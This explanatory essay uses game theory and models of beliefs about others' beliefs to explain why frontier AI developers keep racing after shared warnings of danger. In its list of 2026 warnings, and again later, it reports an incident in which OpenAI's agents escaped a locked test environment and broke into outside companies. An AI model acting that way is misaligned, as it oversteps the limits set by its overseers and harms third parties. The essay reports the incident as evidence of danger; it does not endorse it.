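# Why AI developers respond slowly to shared warnings of risk

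## What a shared warning is and why each developer's response depends on the others

A few companies, the frontier AI developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and several of their leaders also believe that the technology could cause a disaster. A developer that wants to slow down for this reason has to consider what its rivals will do, because if it slows down alone, it will fall behind and much of the danger will remain. All the developers can therefore see evidence of danger and be convinced by it, yet continue at the same pace for a long time.

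Two of these leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, described the difficulty at Davos in January 2026. Their panel was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly every cognitive task. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis expected such systems in five to ten years and thought a "slightly slower pace" than that might be good, though it "would require some coordination." Amodei, who thought they were possible in one to two years, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the adversary he had in mind,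 only he and Hassabis would be competing, and he was "very confident" they could work that out.

Hassabis went further in a separate session. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Sources disagree about who said another line, from the panel: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer and the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, attribute it to Amodei, but the Forum's transcript and a second one that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315* attribute it to Hassabis. In either case, the two men agreed on the substance, and neither offered to slow down first. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities,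 and that the evidence of the preceding months had convinced him.

### Shared warnings and who knows about them

A shared warning is evidence of dangerous capabilities or failures that is relevant to all developers and that each of them can observe, though perhaps not equally well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists several from 2026. The April warning was a jump in capability. Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic disclosed that its models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. The July warning was an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies.

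Evaluation results are a less dramatic kind of shared warning. In a 2025 conversation that Gee also transcribes, Amodei recalled testing in 2023 whether models could help someone make bioweapons by supplying information the person could not find on Google or in a textbook. The models were just beginning to do this, and Anthropic took the result to national security officials. Amodei did not think such laboratory findings were enough to change minds. He asked for evidence perhaps ten times stronger, and feared that without it the world might have to learn from a real disaster.

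We can measure how slowly developers respond to a shared warning by delay and persistence. Delay is the time between the warning and the first change in what developers do. Persistence is how long the old pace continues, wholly or in part, after the warning is widely known. One can be short while the other is long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July incident forced the company to pause its model training, so in that one respect the delay was short, but a brief stop at one developer is little evidence of how long the industry's old pace persists. That old pace is racing, which means developing capabilities at full speed. The alternative is pacing, which means holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match or, in the extreme case, pausing.

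Each developer's response also depends on what it knows about what the others know. A private signal is evidence that only one developer has, such as an unpublished evaluation result. A public signal is evidence or a statement that all developers see, and that each knows the others see. Much evidence falls in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an everyday example. Every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows. Then one student says it aloud. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge. A belief about what others believe, or about what they believe others believe, is a higher-order belief. Developers could be in the same position as the students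 before one spoke if, for instance, each found the same dangerous ability in its own models and none published the finding.

### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to continue at full speed or slow down. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and each pair lists the developer's own payoff first.

| What happens | Before the warning | After the warning |
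|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Both slow | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| The developer slows, its rival continues | 1, 6 | 0, 3 |
| The developer continues, its rival slows | 6, 1 | 3, 0 |

Before the warning, if its rival slows, a developer gets 6 by continuing and 5 by slowing. If its rival continues, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 1 by slowing. Continuing is better whatever the rival does, so both continue and get 4 each, though each would get 5 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

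The warning lowers the payoffs for every outcome in which at least one developer continues, because both now take the danger of continuing seriously. A developer that continues while its rival slows still wins customers, but its payoff drops from 6 to 3 because any disaster would hit it too. Each developer now does best by matching its rival. If the rival slows, slowing gives 5 and continuing gives 3. If the rival continues, slowing gives 0 and continuing gives 1.

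Slowing is at least as good as continuing for a developer that thinks the chance of its rival slowing is at least one in three. If p is that chance, slowing is worth 5p on average and continuing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so slowing is at least as good when 5p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/3. A developer that puts the chance at 30% expects 1.5 from slowing and 1.6 from continuing, so it continues. At 40%, it expects 2.0 from slowing and 1.8 from continuing, so it slows.

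Economists call actions strategic complements when each party has more reason to take the action as others take it. After the warning, a developer that slows scores one point less than it would by continuing if its rival continues, and two points more if its rival slows. Slowing was a strategic complement before the warning too, but it was always the worse choice, by three points if the rival continued and by one if the rival slowed. The warning matters because it makes slowing the better choice when the rival also slows.

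Now suppose that each developer puts the chance of the other slowing at 20%, perhaps because neither has ever seen the other slow. Both keep racing, as they did before the warning. Racing together now leaves each developer four points worse off than slowing together, compared with one point before the warning. A warning can therefore change developers' preferences without changing their behavior. In this example, an outsider who saw no change in behavior might wrongly conclude that the developers had ignored the evidence.

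A developer's low confidence that its rival will slow can come from its beliefs about what the rival believes. Suppose the warning worries both developers, but each thinks there is only a 25% chance that the other is worried. An unworried rival will continue regardless, so each puts the chance of the other slowing at no more than 25%. That is below the one-in-three threshold, so both continue. Even if each becomes sure that the other is worried, the problem can remain. A developer may still think that its rival is unsure whether the worry is shared. It should then expect the rival to continue, and it does best to continue as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same regress with two spouses who lose each other in a department store. Each should go to a given floor only if sufficiently confident that the other will go there, and the other's choice depends on the same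 kind of expectation.

More rivals make the condition harder to meet. Suppose a single developer that keeps racing is enough to spoil the benefit of slowing down. If a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is only 24%. This is one way to interpret Amodei's remarks at Davos. He trusted that he and Hassabis could reach an understanding, but still saw no way to slow down while a competitor outside that understanding kept racing.

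### When the problem is one of matching

The example assumes that the danger looks large enough that a developer would rather slow down with its rival than race past it, which may not hold. It also assumes that one developer's restraint does not give the others a stronger reason to speed up.

The confidence a developer needs that its rival will slow depends first on the size of the danger. Let s be how far the warning has moved the payoffs from the table's first column (s = 0) toward the second (s = 1). Racing past a slower rival then yields 6 − 3s, which stays above the 5 from joint slowing until s reaches one third. Below that point the prisoner's dilemma remains, and a developer does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow. Above it, a developer needs a confidence of at least (3 − 2s)/(2 + s) that its rival will slow. This is 80% halfway between the columns and,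 at the second column, the one in three found earlier. If the danger kept growing at the same rate, the required confidence would reach zero at s = 1.5, and beyond that a developer would slow even if it were sure that its rival would race.

Models of AI companies divide up in a similar way. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the outcome depends largely on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that none has happened yet. When the rate is low, only racing can last; in a middle range, either racing or pacing can; and when it is high, only pacing can. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experimental game in which two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 each, before accounting for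 the accumulated risk of losing everything. Two unsafe players therefore do better than two safe ones until that risk passes about 13%. Even above this level, the unsafe choice remains more tempting in every round, so a higher risk need not produce a matching problem.

The second part of the condition is more contested. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that acceleration beats restraint whatever competitors do, because an actor who accelerates gains a decisive first-mover advantage if they hold back, and one who holds back becomes obsolete if they do not. But this argument is about market and strategic position, and it works only as long as an actor's own share of the danger is small compared with the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the dominant strategy and contends that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race, which is much closer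 to matching. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that if one company stopped, its rivals would simply race ahead, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). This warning fits both views. Rivals who merely keep going put a company that slows alone at a disadvantage, as in the second column of the table, but they might still slow if others did too, whereas rivals who would race harder because a competitor had dropped back would not.

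Public remarks do not show which situation developers are in. Transformer and Axios both call it a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh cite the Davos exchange as a sign that each company would slow if the others did. But a developer in a true prisoner's dilemma would also favor a pause that bound everyone, since it prefers 5 to 4. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement in July asking the US government for help in building the tools for a slowdown, which is also consistent with either situation. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a developer would keep racing if it knew that its rivals had slowed and that it could race without penalty, and nobody asked Hassabis or Amodei this on the panel. There is better evidence that the perceived danger has grown. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, notes that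 Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, and now describes the situation as "totally different." Such a change moves a developer from the first column toward the second, though one executive's account cannot show how far the others have moved.

### Information about the danger and information about rivals

Two kinds of information could therefore shorten a delay. The first is about how dangerous it is to continue, and comes from evaluations, incident reports and safety research. In the example, it changes the payoffs, and therefore how confident a developer must be that its rivals will heed the warning before it is willing to do so itself. The second is about what rivals are doing or will do, and comes from inspections, disclosures of internal progress and verified commitments. It changes how confident the developer is that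 they will heed the warning.

Evidence about the danger cannot always substitute for evidence about what the rival will do, or vice versa. Consider a developer in the second column of the table that gives its rival a 20% chance of slowing. Another study confirming the danger it already believes in would not make it slow. As long as it put the rival's chance of slowing at 20%, it would slow only on evidence of a distinctly greater danger (s of about 1.2). Credible news that raised that chance to 35% would be enough by itself. A developer that thinks the danger is slight would not slow even with proof that its rival had, because the proof would only assure it of the 6 points from racing ahead.

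Developers also need timely information about their rivals. The monitoring lag is the time it takes a developer to learn that a rival has slowed down or sped up. During that time, a company that has slowed down may be falling behind without knowing it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, even though both companies in their model know exactly how the danger grows.

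## How beliefs about other people's beliefs slow a response

Two developers can both be alarmed and still race, because each doubts that the other is alarmed. How long this can go on depends on how quickly the doubt fades. *Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Effects of Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 2001) models how quickly similar doubt fades among firms that set prices after a change in total spending. Each firm sees the news imperfectly and wants to do roughly what the others do. Developers face a similar difficulty, but applying the model to them is an analogy.

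Woodford argued that changes in monetary policy affect production for so long because a firm can know that spending has risen and still be unsure whether its competitors know, or whether they know that others know. When a central bank loosens policy, people eventually spend more money. If every firm at once raised its prices in proportion, the higher spending would buy the same goods as before and production would not change. In the American estimates that Woodford cites, however, the effect on production peaks six quarters after an unexpected interest-rate cut and is still more than a third of its peak after ten quarters. An older theory, from the economist Robert Lucas, was that firms did not yet know that spending had risen everywhere. But money-supply figures come out within weeks and interest rates within a day, so that kind of ignorance should not last for years.

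### From one belief to a chain of beliefs

A firm in the model wants its price to depend partly on total spending and partly on the average price that other firms charge. It sees neither exactly. Write θ for the level of spending, a for the average price, and E_i for firm i's best estimate from what it has seen. Firm i then sets the price

a_i = ξ E_i[θ] + (1 − ξ) E_i[a]

The number ξ (xi) is the weight on the true state of the world, θ, and 1 − ξ is the weight on what others do. When ξ is below 1, the firms' prices are strategic complements. If θ were common knowledge, every firm would choose a price equal to θ regardless of ξ, so the weight affects how fast prices adjust but not their final level.

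Averaging this equation over all firms makes the average price depend on the average estimate of θ and on the average estimate of the average price. But the average price obeys the same equation, so we can substitute the equation into itself. Doing this once brings in the average estimate of the average estimate of θ. Repeating it without end gives

a = ξ θ⁽¹⁾ + ξ(1 − ξ) θ⁽²⁾ + ξ(1 − ξ)² θ⁽³⁾ + …

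Here θ⁽¹⁾ is firms' average belief about spending, θ⁽²⁾ is their average belief about θ⁽¹⁾, and so on. Woodford considers ξ = 0.15 plausible for the United States. At that value, firms' own beliefs about spending get only 15% of the weight. More than half falls on beliefs above the fourth level, and more than a quarter on beliefs above the eighth.

This holds even if no manager thinks through eight levels. Angeletos and Lian (2018), in *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge*, point out that people in such models only need to forecast prices and incomes in a way that is consistent with how others really behave. Economists use the chain to work out what those forecasts must be.

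### Why beliefs about others lag behind

Suppose everyone expects θ to be 0, and it jumps to 8. Each party gets a reading of θ with some error, and the readings average 8. A sensible party weighs its reading against its earlier expectation. If it trusts the two equally, it moves halfway to the reading, so the average estimate is now 4.

This party believes that θ is about 4, so it expects the others' readings to scatter around 4. It also expects the others to move halfway toward their readings, as it did, so it puts their average estimate at 2. By the same reasoning, it expects the others to put the average estimate at 1. Each level of belief has moved half as far as the one below it, even though nobody has made a mistake and all have equally good evidence.

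New readings in later periods gradually raise every level toward 8, and the higher levels get there last. Woodford simulated this with errors whose variance is four times that of a typical change in spending. Firms' own estimates make about 40% of the full adjustment in the first period and about 80% within two more. Beliefs at the eighth level move a fifth as far in the first period and do not reach 80% until nine periods after the change. Woodford's equations imply first-period movements of 39%, 24% and 19% for the first three levels, so the biggest drop comes early in the chain.

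### How long the gap lasts

The model has an exact solution when spending follows a random walk, meaning that it changes by an unpredictable amount each period and every change is permanent. These changes have variance σu². Each firm sees the current level of spending plus its own error, which is new each period and has variance σv². Firms know both variances and make the best statistical use of all their past readings, but they learn nothing from each other's prices.

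In each period, the average price then closes a fixed share k of the gap between where it is and where spending warrants it to be. That share is the positive solution of

(σv²/σu²)k² + ξk − ξ = 0

and the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − k each period. The table shows the results when σv²/σu² = 4, as in Woodford's simulation. The last column counts the period of the change as the first of the four.

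| Weight on the state (ξ) | Factor by which the gap shrinks each period (1 − k) | Half-life of the gap, in periods | Share of the adjustment made after four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 0.15 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 13.9 | 18% |

The parties in the first row ignore each other, so that row also shows how fast each party's own estimate catches up with the truth. This speed is the same in every row because ξ does not affect what anyone sees. After four periods, the average party has learned 86% of what happened. When ξ = 0.01, it has acted on only 18%, and the whole difference comes from uncertainty about the other parties.

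Huo and Pedroni (2020), in *A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests*, found that parties that care about each other's actions respond, on average, just like parties that care only about the truth but have worse evidence. The variance of the errors in that worse evidence is the actual variance divided by ξ. With ξ = 0.15, a variance ratio of 4 has the same effect as a ratio of about 27 would have on parties that ignored each other. With ξ = 0.01, the equivalent ratio is 400.

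The cause of a slow response is hard to diagnose because parties with poor evidence and little interest in each other can produce the same average path as parties with good evidence and a strong wish to move together. Huo and Pedroni suggest separating the two cases with data on individuals, such as surveys of what people forecast and how far their forecasts disagree. If the model carries over to AI developers, we cannot tell from the industry's pace alone whether they doubted the warning or each other. We would also need to know what individual developers believed at the time.

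Even when the evidence is good, actions can lag well behind estimates. Suppose the errors are small, with a variance only a quarter that of a typical change, and ξ = 0.01. In the first period, each party's estimate then moves 83% of the way to full adjustment, but its action moves only 18%. After four periods, the estimates are more than 99% of the way there and the actions 55%. Woodford shows that if perceptions are even slightly imperfect, the gap can last arbitrarily long when ξ is small enough.

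### Published information and announcements

In Woodford's model, the true level of spending is public and every firm looks at it, but managers have limited attention, so each takes in the figures with some error. Decision-makers can therefore have an inaccurate picture even when the information is published. If attention is the bottleneck, publishing more or better figures will not remove it.

A developer's safety report might be in the same position. It can be on a public website for months, and a rival's safety staff can read all of it, while the rival's chief executive still hasn't taken in the main finding. The developer that published the report can't easily tell whether this has happened. Such a report is a shared warning but not yet a public signal.

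People can also pay more attention to some kinds of news than to others. In Woodford's example, firms observe changes in technology exactly, and know that all the others do too, but see changes in demand only with error. They adjust fully to changes in technology at once, but slowly to changes in demand. A slow response to one warning is therefore weak evidence that the response to the next will be slow.

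Angeletos and Lian study announcements about the future, and their main example is a central bank that promises low interest rates several years ahead. The promise affects people directly because borrowing will be cheaper. It also affects them indirectly. A household spends more today if it expects others to spend more later, because their spending will become its income. Doubt about whether others have noticed the promise weakens the indirect effect but not the direct one.

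The further away the promised date, the more the promise is weakened. In a simple version of their model, what a party does today depends on what it expects to do next period, with weight γ, and on what it expects others to do then, with weight α. If the promise is common knowledge, each period of distance multiplies its effect on today's actions by γ + α. If each party instead believes there is a chance λ that any other party has taken in the promise, the multiplier becomes γ + λα for every period except the last. With weights of 0.5 each, chosen for illustration, and λ = 0.75, a promise about an action four periods away has 67% of the effect it would have under common knowledge, and a promise about one twelve periods away has 23%.

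Angeletos and Lian calculate a larger effect in a standard model of the whole economy. If everyone who hears the promise thinks there is a 25% chance that any other person missed it or did not trust it, a promise about interest rates five years ahead has only about a tenth of its full effect. The calculation measures the response relative to how far people's own expectations of interest rates have moved, so their own disbelief does not explain the weak response. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about three tenths if firms change their prices less often, and Angeletos and Lian guessed the 25% because they lacked evidence.

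An agreement among AI developers to slow down at a future date would be a similar announcement. Whether a developer orders fewer chips today depends partly on whether it expects rivals to be planning for a slower pace next quarter, and their plans depend on what they expect of others. If the analogy holds, the later such an agreement starts, the less it would change what developers do today. Angeletos and Lian similarly conclude that governments have a reason to spend stimulus money early instead of announcing it for later.

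They also find that the weakening fades as people learn more, because people's beliefs about what others believe catch up with their own beliefs. The effect reverses when each party wants to do less of something as others do more of it, so that doubt about others' awareness produces an overreaction. If one developer's restraint mainly gave its rivals a stronger reason to speed up, uncertainty about whether those rivals had noticed a warning would make the developer respond more strongly to it.

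### What managers believe about other managers

Evidence on real higher-order beliefs is scarce, and the best comes from ordinary businesses. In *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues asked managers at 1,025 firms in New Zealand what inflation they expected and what they thought other managers expected. The two averages were almost identical. This does not contradict Woodford, because a comparison at one date cannot show which kind of belief would change faster after a shock.

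A basic model of this kind, with public and private information, correctly predicts that managers' guesses about each other vary less than their own forecasts and that managers are more certain of those guesses. But it also implies that managers' own forecasts should perfectly predict their guesses about others, and the forecasts did not. The model is also wrong about how managers respond to new information. Telling them what other managers thought their peers expected shifted their views more than telling them what other managers expected themselves.

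Coibion and colleagues' model fits the data best when it assumes that managers have different long-run views about inflation. Managers know their own view and allow for it when guessing what others think. Something similar may apply to AI developers, who have long disagreed about how dangerous AI is. A chief executive who knows she is unusually worried would expect her rivals to be less worried, even after a warning that alarmed them all.

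The size of the lag is harder to estimate. *Incomplete Information, Higher-Order Beliefs and Price Inertia* (Angeletos and La'O, 2009) shows that the precision of people's information does not in general determine how their higher-order beliefs respond. Calculating how slowly prices adjust also requires data on those beliefs or on people's inflation forecasts. So even if we knew exactly how accurate developers' evaluations are, we could not calculate from that alone how long developers will keep to their old pace.

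### From price setters to AI developers

To apply the model to AI developers, let θ be the restraint that the danger would justify if everyone knew about it and knew that everyone knew. The average price becomes developers' average restraint. The weight ξ is the share of the justified restraint that a developer would adopt if it were sure of the danger and sure that no rival would slow at all. Nobody has measured this share. Anthropic's warning in June 2026 that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped suggests that the share may be low.

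The time scale is also uncertain because it depends on the length of a period, which is the time between one round of evidence and the next. If a period is a month, the half-life for ξ = 0.15 is between three and four months. If it is a quarter, the half-life is almost eleven months. Both figures assume that the evidence has the same variance ratio of 4, but there is no particular reason to expect this.

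A more serious assumption in Woodford's model is that firms adjust fully once the facts are common knowledge. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma, however, would keep racing even if each knew exactly how worried the others were. The model can therefore explain a slow response only where developers would rather slow down together than race ahead.

Woodford's firms start to adjust in the first period, if only slightly, so the model shows persistence but no delay, as defined for developers. Real developers differ from these firms in ways that could cause a delay.

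### Few developers, who watch each other

Woodford assumes a continuum of firms, so many that each is negligible, whereas only a handful of developers lead in AI. The basic lag would still occur, because the example where θ jumped to 8 did not depend on the number of parties. With only two, each would still estimate 4 and expect the other to estimate 2. Huo and Pedroni also extend their result to networks in which parties differ in what they know and whose actions they care about.

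Having only a few developers makes the industry's response less smooth. Individual errors cancel out across countless firms, but the average error of five developers still has a fifth of the variance of one developer's error. At a variance ratio of 4, that is 80% of the variance of a typical change in the danger itself. One developer's misreading of the evidence could therefore visibly speed up or slow down the whole industry. A large developer can also hope to bring others along by moving first, which no firm in Woodford's model can do.

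A few people can also talk to each other directly. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei each spoke well of a slower timeline on a shared stage, and each knew the other was listening. That must have left little room for the kind of doubt Woodford describes on that point. Such doubt could still apply to their views of later evidence, and to developers that were not on the stage.

Unlike Woodford's firms, which learn only from their own readings, developers also watch their rivals, and this could make a large difference. If every firm could see last period's average price exactly, it could work out the level of spending. All firms would know that the others could do the same, and the gap would last only one period. But developers usually can't see their rivals' training runs, only their product launches, job advertisements and data centers. Huo and Pedroni show that their result still holds when parties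 learn from each other's actions, so a wish to move together still has the same effect as making the evidence worse. They add that there may then be more than one equilibrium, in which case more than one speed of adjustment is possible.

Watching what others do also helps least when actions lag furthest behind opinions. With ξ = 0.01 and a variance ratio of 4, the average opinion moves 39% of the way in the first period and the average action only 5%. Someone who watches only behavior therefore sees a change about an eighth as large as the change in opinion, and could easily miss it. A developer may even take its rivals' steady pace as a sign that they are not worried, which matters in models where each party waits for others to act first.

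### Slowing in steps

Firms in the model can change their prices by any amount in every period, but developers make large decisions at intervals, such as when they plan a training run. Woodford compares the model with a standard alternative in which firms know everything but reconsider their prices only at random moments. When spending follows a random walk, the two models produce the same average path. A variance ratio of 4 corresponds to a 39% chance of reconsidering in each period, if firms care about the future almost as much as the present. Occasional decisions could therefore explain the slow path in the table even if nobody were uncertain about what others believe.

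The two explanations differ when the change keeps building after the first sign, as the danger from AI might. Fully informed firms make a large adjustment at their first opportunity, because they know more change is coming and may not get another chance to adjust soon. Firms that are unsure whether the others have noticed do little at first, then catch up quickly once they become confident that the others have. By analogy, if AI developers did little for a long time and then rushed to slow down, that would suggest they had doubted whether their rivals saw the danger. If whichever developers happened to be making plans made strong early moves, that would suggest the slow response came from the timing of decisions.

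All-or-nothing choices change the result more, because they can prevent the adjustment that is only slow in Woodford's model. Suppose that a developer must either pause or continue, and picks whichever is closer to its ideal level of restraint, where 0 means continuing and 1 means a pause that the danger fully justifies. If ξ = 0.15, a developer that is certain of the danger but expects no rival to pause has an ideal of 0.15, so it continues. Its rivals reason the same way, so none of them pauses. If each expected all the others to pause, the ideal would be 1 and they all would. Both outcomes are stable whenever ξ is below one half, and further confirmation of the same danger does not move developers from continuing to pausing.

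### A clear public event

In Woodford's model, the lag would end as soon as the change became common knowledge, because beliefs at every level would move to the true value and prices would catch up. The lag can therefore last only until some event makes the danger plain to everyone and everyone can see that the others have noticed it too.

Firms can adjust quickly even when the event is not perfectly clear. If the variance of the errors is a hundredth that of a typical change, firms with ξ = 0.15 make 94% of the adjustment in the first period, and even those with ξ = 0.01 make 62%. Huo and Pedroni, discussing work by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, explain that public evidence also counts for more than private evidence of the same quality because it is a better guide to what others will do.

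The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, came closer to such an event than any evaluation report. Every leading developer could be confident that the others had heard of it, but they might still have disagreed about what it meant. One developer could see it as a sign that current training methods are unsafe everywhere, while another could blame poor security at one company. Angeletos and Lian note that differing interpretations can revive the same doubts even when an announcement is fully public.

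Developers might keep racing even if they all interpret the event the same way. If pausing is all or nothing and ξ is below one half, racing together remains stable even after the danger becomes common knowledge.

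## Waiting for others to move first

Unlike Woodford's firms, a developer may do nothing for a while after a warning, either because it hopes to learn from what its rivals do or because it cannot tell whether it noticed the danger early or late. Economists have modeled the first reason with companies deciding whether to invest, and the second with traders in an overpriced market. Their models were not about AI, so what follows about developers is an analogy.

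### Learning from what others do

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models companies in a recession. Some of them find an investment opportunity, which is a sign that conditions have improved. A company that invests reveals that it had an opportunity, so each would like to see how many others invest before it commits its own money. But if all of them wait, none learns anything. A company's return does not depend on whether the others invest, so information is the only reason to wait.

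*Notes on Information and Coordination* (Chamley, 2020) reduces the model to two parties, which can be restated as two AI developers. Suppose a worrying evaluation result is either a sign of real danger or a fluke. If the danger is real, both developers have found the result in their own models. If it is a fluke, only one has, and each is equally likely to be that one. Neither publishes. A developer that slows down loses c and gains 1 if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, whatever its rival does. Let μ be the probability that a developer with the result assigns to the danger being real, and let δ be the discount factor on the value of slowing down if the developer waits one period.

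Slowing now is worth μ − c on average. Suppose the developer waits instead, and that a rival with the same result slows in this period with probability z. If the developer sees its rival slow, it knows that the danger is real and slows in the next period. If it sees nothing, it carries on. Waiting is therefore worth δμz(1 − c). If the rival were certain to slow, waiting would reveal the truth and would be the better choice. If the rival were certain to wait, waiting would reveal nothing and only waste time. In equilibrium each developer leaves the matter partly to chance, with z at the level that makes the two options equally good:

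μ − c = δμz(1 − c)

If a developer initially considers a real danger and a fluke equally likely, finding the result raises its estimate of the probability that the danger is real to 67%. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, each developer then slows with a probability of 56%. When the danger is real, there is a 20% chance that both wait. Each then sees its rival carry on and lowers its estimate to 47%, which is too low to justify the cost of slowing. Neither ever slows, although both have correct evidence. If slowing costs 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance of this outcome rises to 52%.

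On average, the developers gain nothing from watching each other. Each expects μ − c, the same as if it could not see its rival, because waiting loses them as much as they gain from learning.

Faster reactions reduce the information that comes out. If a period is so long that δ is 0.5 or less, both developers in the example slow down immediately, because news of the rival's choice would arrive too late to be worth waiting for. As the period gets shorter, a developer loses less by waiting, z falls toward 50%, and the chance that both wait despite real danger rises toward 25%. The waiting is soon over, because a developer that sees no move in the first period never moves. Chamley concluded in an earlier book, *Rational Herds* (2003), that the overall effect of faster reactions is ambiguous, because less information comes out but it comes sooner.

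Inaction becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose five developers have the result if the danger is real, only one has it if the result is a fluke, and each developer who has it still believes there is a two in three chance that the danger is real. Each then slows with a probability of only 18%, and the chance that none of them slows when the danger is real rises from 20% to 36%. That chance approaches 44% as the number of developers increases further. In Chamley and Gale's general model with many companies, investment is negligible at first. Then either enough companies have invested for the rest to infer that conditions are good, and they all follow, or investment stops permanently. If the companies are also patient, they almost never invest by mistake, but they may all fail to invest when they should.

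The problem disappears if everyone knows who will go last. Suppose both developers know that B will never slow unless A already has. A can learn nothing by waiting, so it slows at once if it has the result. B then learns the truth and follows. But when reactions are fast, this arrangement is worth 0.17 to A and 0.33 to B, so each would rather be B. The burden of acting can cause the same standoff without any uncertainty. *Rational Herds* gives the example of a hot room where everyone wants the window open but waits for somebody else to get up.

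### When a rival's steady pace is reassuring

Developers are already racing, so their choice is more like whether to leave a project than whether to enter one. In *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, Murto and Välimäki (2010) model players who pay to stay in a project without knowing whether it suits them. Players whom it suits occasionally have a success that the others can't see. A player who has had no success grows more pessimistic every period. But a rival that stays may have had one, and since the players' prospects are related, this suggests that the project may suit the others too. Players therefore stay longer than they would if they could not see each other.

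When one player finally leaves, the others become more pessimistic, and several may follow in a wave. The wave ends when a period passes without a departure, or when every player without a success has left. Unlike players in Chamley and Gale's model, players in this one cannot wait forever, because each keeps collecting its own evidence. But when prospects are poor, they find out too late. A developer's safety staff could be in a similar position if their own results get more worrying each quarter while no rival slows down, which suggests that rivals have found nothing serious.

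These models all leave out the matching problem, in which slowing down benefits a developer only if others slow down too. Chamley and Zhou (2022), in *Delay and Learning in Coordination*, study investments that pay off only if total investment passes a level nobody knows exactly. Those who wait can see whether early investment was large or small. When the time between decisions is short, investors coordinate less than they would if each had only one chance to act.

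### Not knowing how early one learned

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) asked why professional traders hold shares that they know are overpriced. In their model, the share price grows at a rate g, higher than the return r on a safe asset. At a random moment, with a chance λ of arriving in any period, the price rises above what the shares are worth. Traders discover this one after another over the next η periods. A trader who has just found out cannot tell whether she is among the first or the last to know. The price collapses once a fraction κ of the traders have sold, and those still holding shares take the loss.

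A trader would like to sell just before the crowd does. Each period that she stays in earns her g − r more than the safe asset would, but the price may collapse before she gets out. She sells when the chance of a collapse in the next moment, multiplied by what she would lose in it, exceeds that extra gain. In equilibrium every trader waits equally long after her own discovery. (The few who find out very soon after the shares begin to rise are an exception.) If the true value of the shares grows at the safe rate once they are overpriced, the wait is

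τ = ln[λ / (λ − (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)))] / (g − r) − ηκ

The table uses this formula with g − r = 2% and λ = 1% per period. All times are in periods, and those in the third and fifth columns are measured from the moment the shares become overpriced.

| Spread of discovery dates (η) | Share of traders who must sell (κ) | Enough traders know after | Each trader's wait (τ) | Collapse comes after | Fall in price |
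|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 4.2 | 29.2 | 44% |
| 90 | 50% | 45 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 72% |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 13.8 | 53.8 | 66% |

In the first row, a trader about to sell faces a 4.5% chance per period of a collapse that would cut the price by 44%, which just balances the 2% she gains by staying. In the last row, after 50 periods every trader knows that the shares are overpriced, yet the price keeps rising for almost four more periods.

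Traders wait longer when the dates on which they discover the bubble are more spread out, because each finds it harder to guess when the others will sell and to sell just before them. They also wait longer when more of them must sell to bring the price down. If the spread is wide enough, the traders never cause the collapse, and the price falls only when the bubble reaches its maximum size, perhaps long after all of them knew about it. If they all found out at the same moment, each would try to sell before the rest, and the price would collapse immediately.

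The chain of beliefs from Woodford's model appears here too. In the first row, half the traders know after 25 periods, but half of them know that half know only after 50, and each further level takes another 25. The price collapses before the traders reach the second level.

Abreu and Brunnermeier give an example from the internet boom. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed a large fund for George Soros, knew technology shares were overvalued but expected the boom to last longer. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The manager of Tiger, another well-known fund, had refused to buy such shares, and the fund closed because its returns could not keep up.

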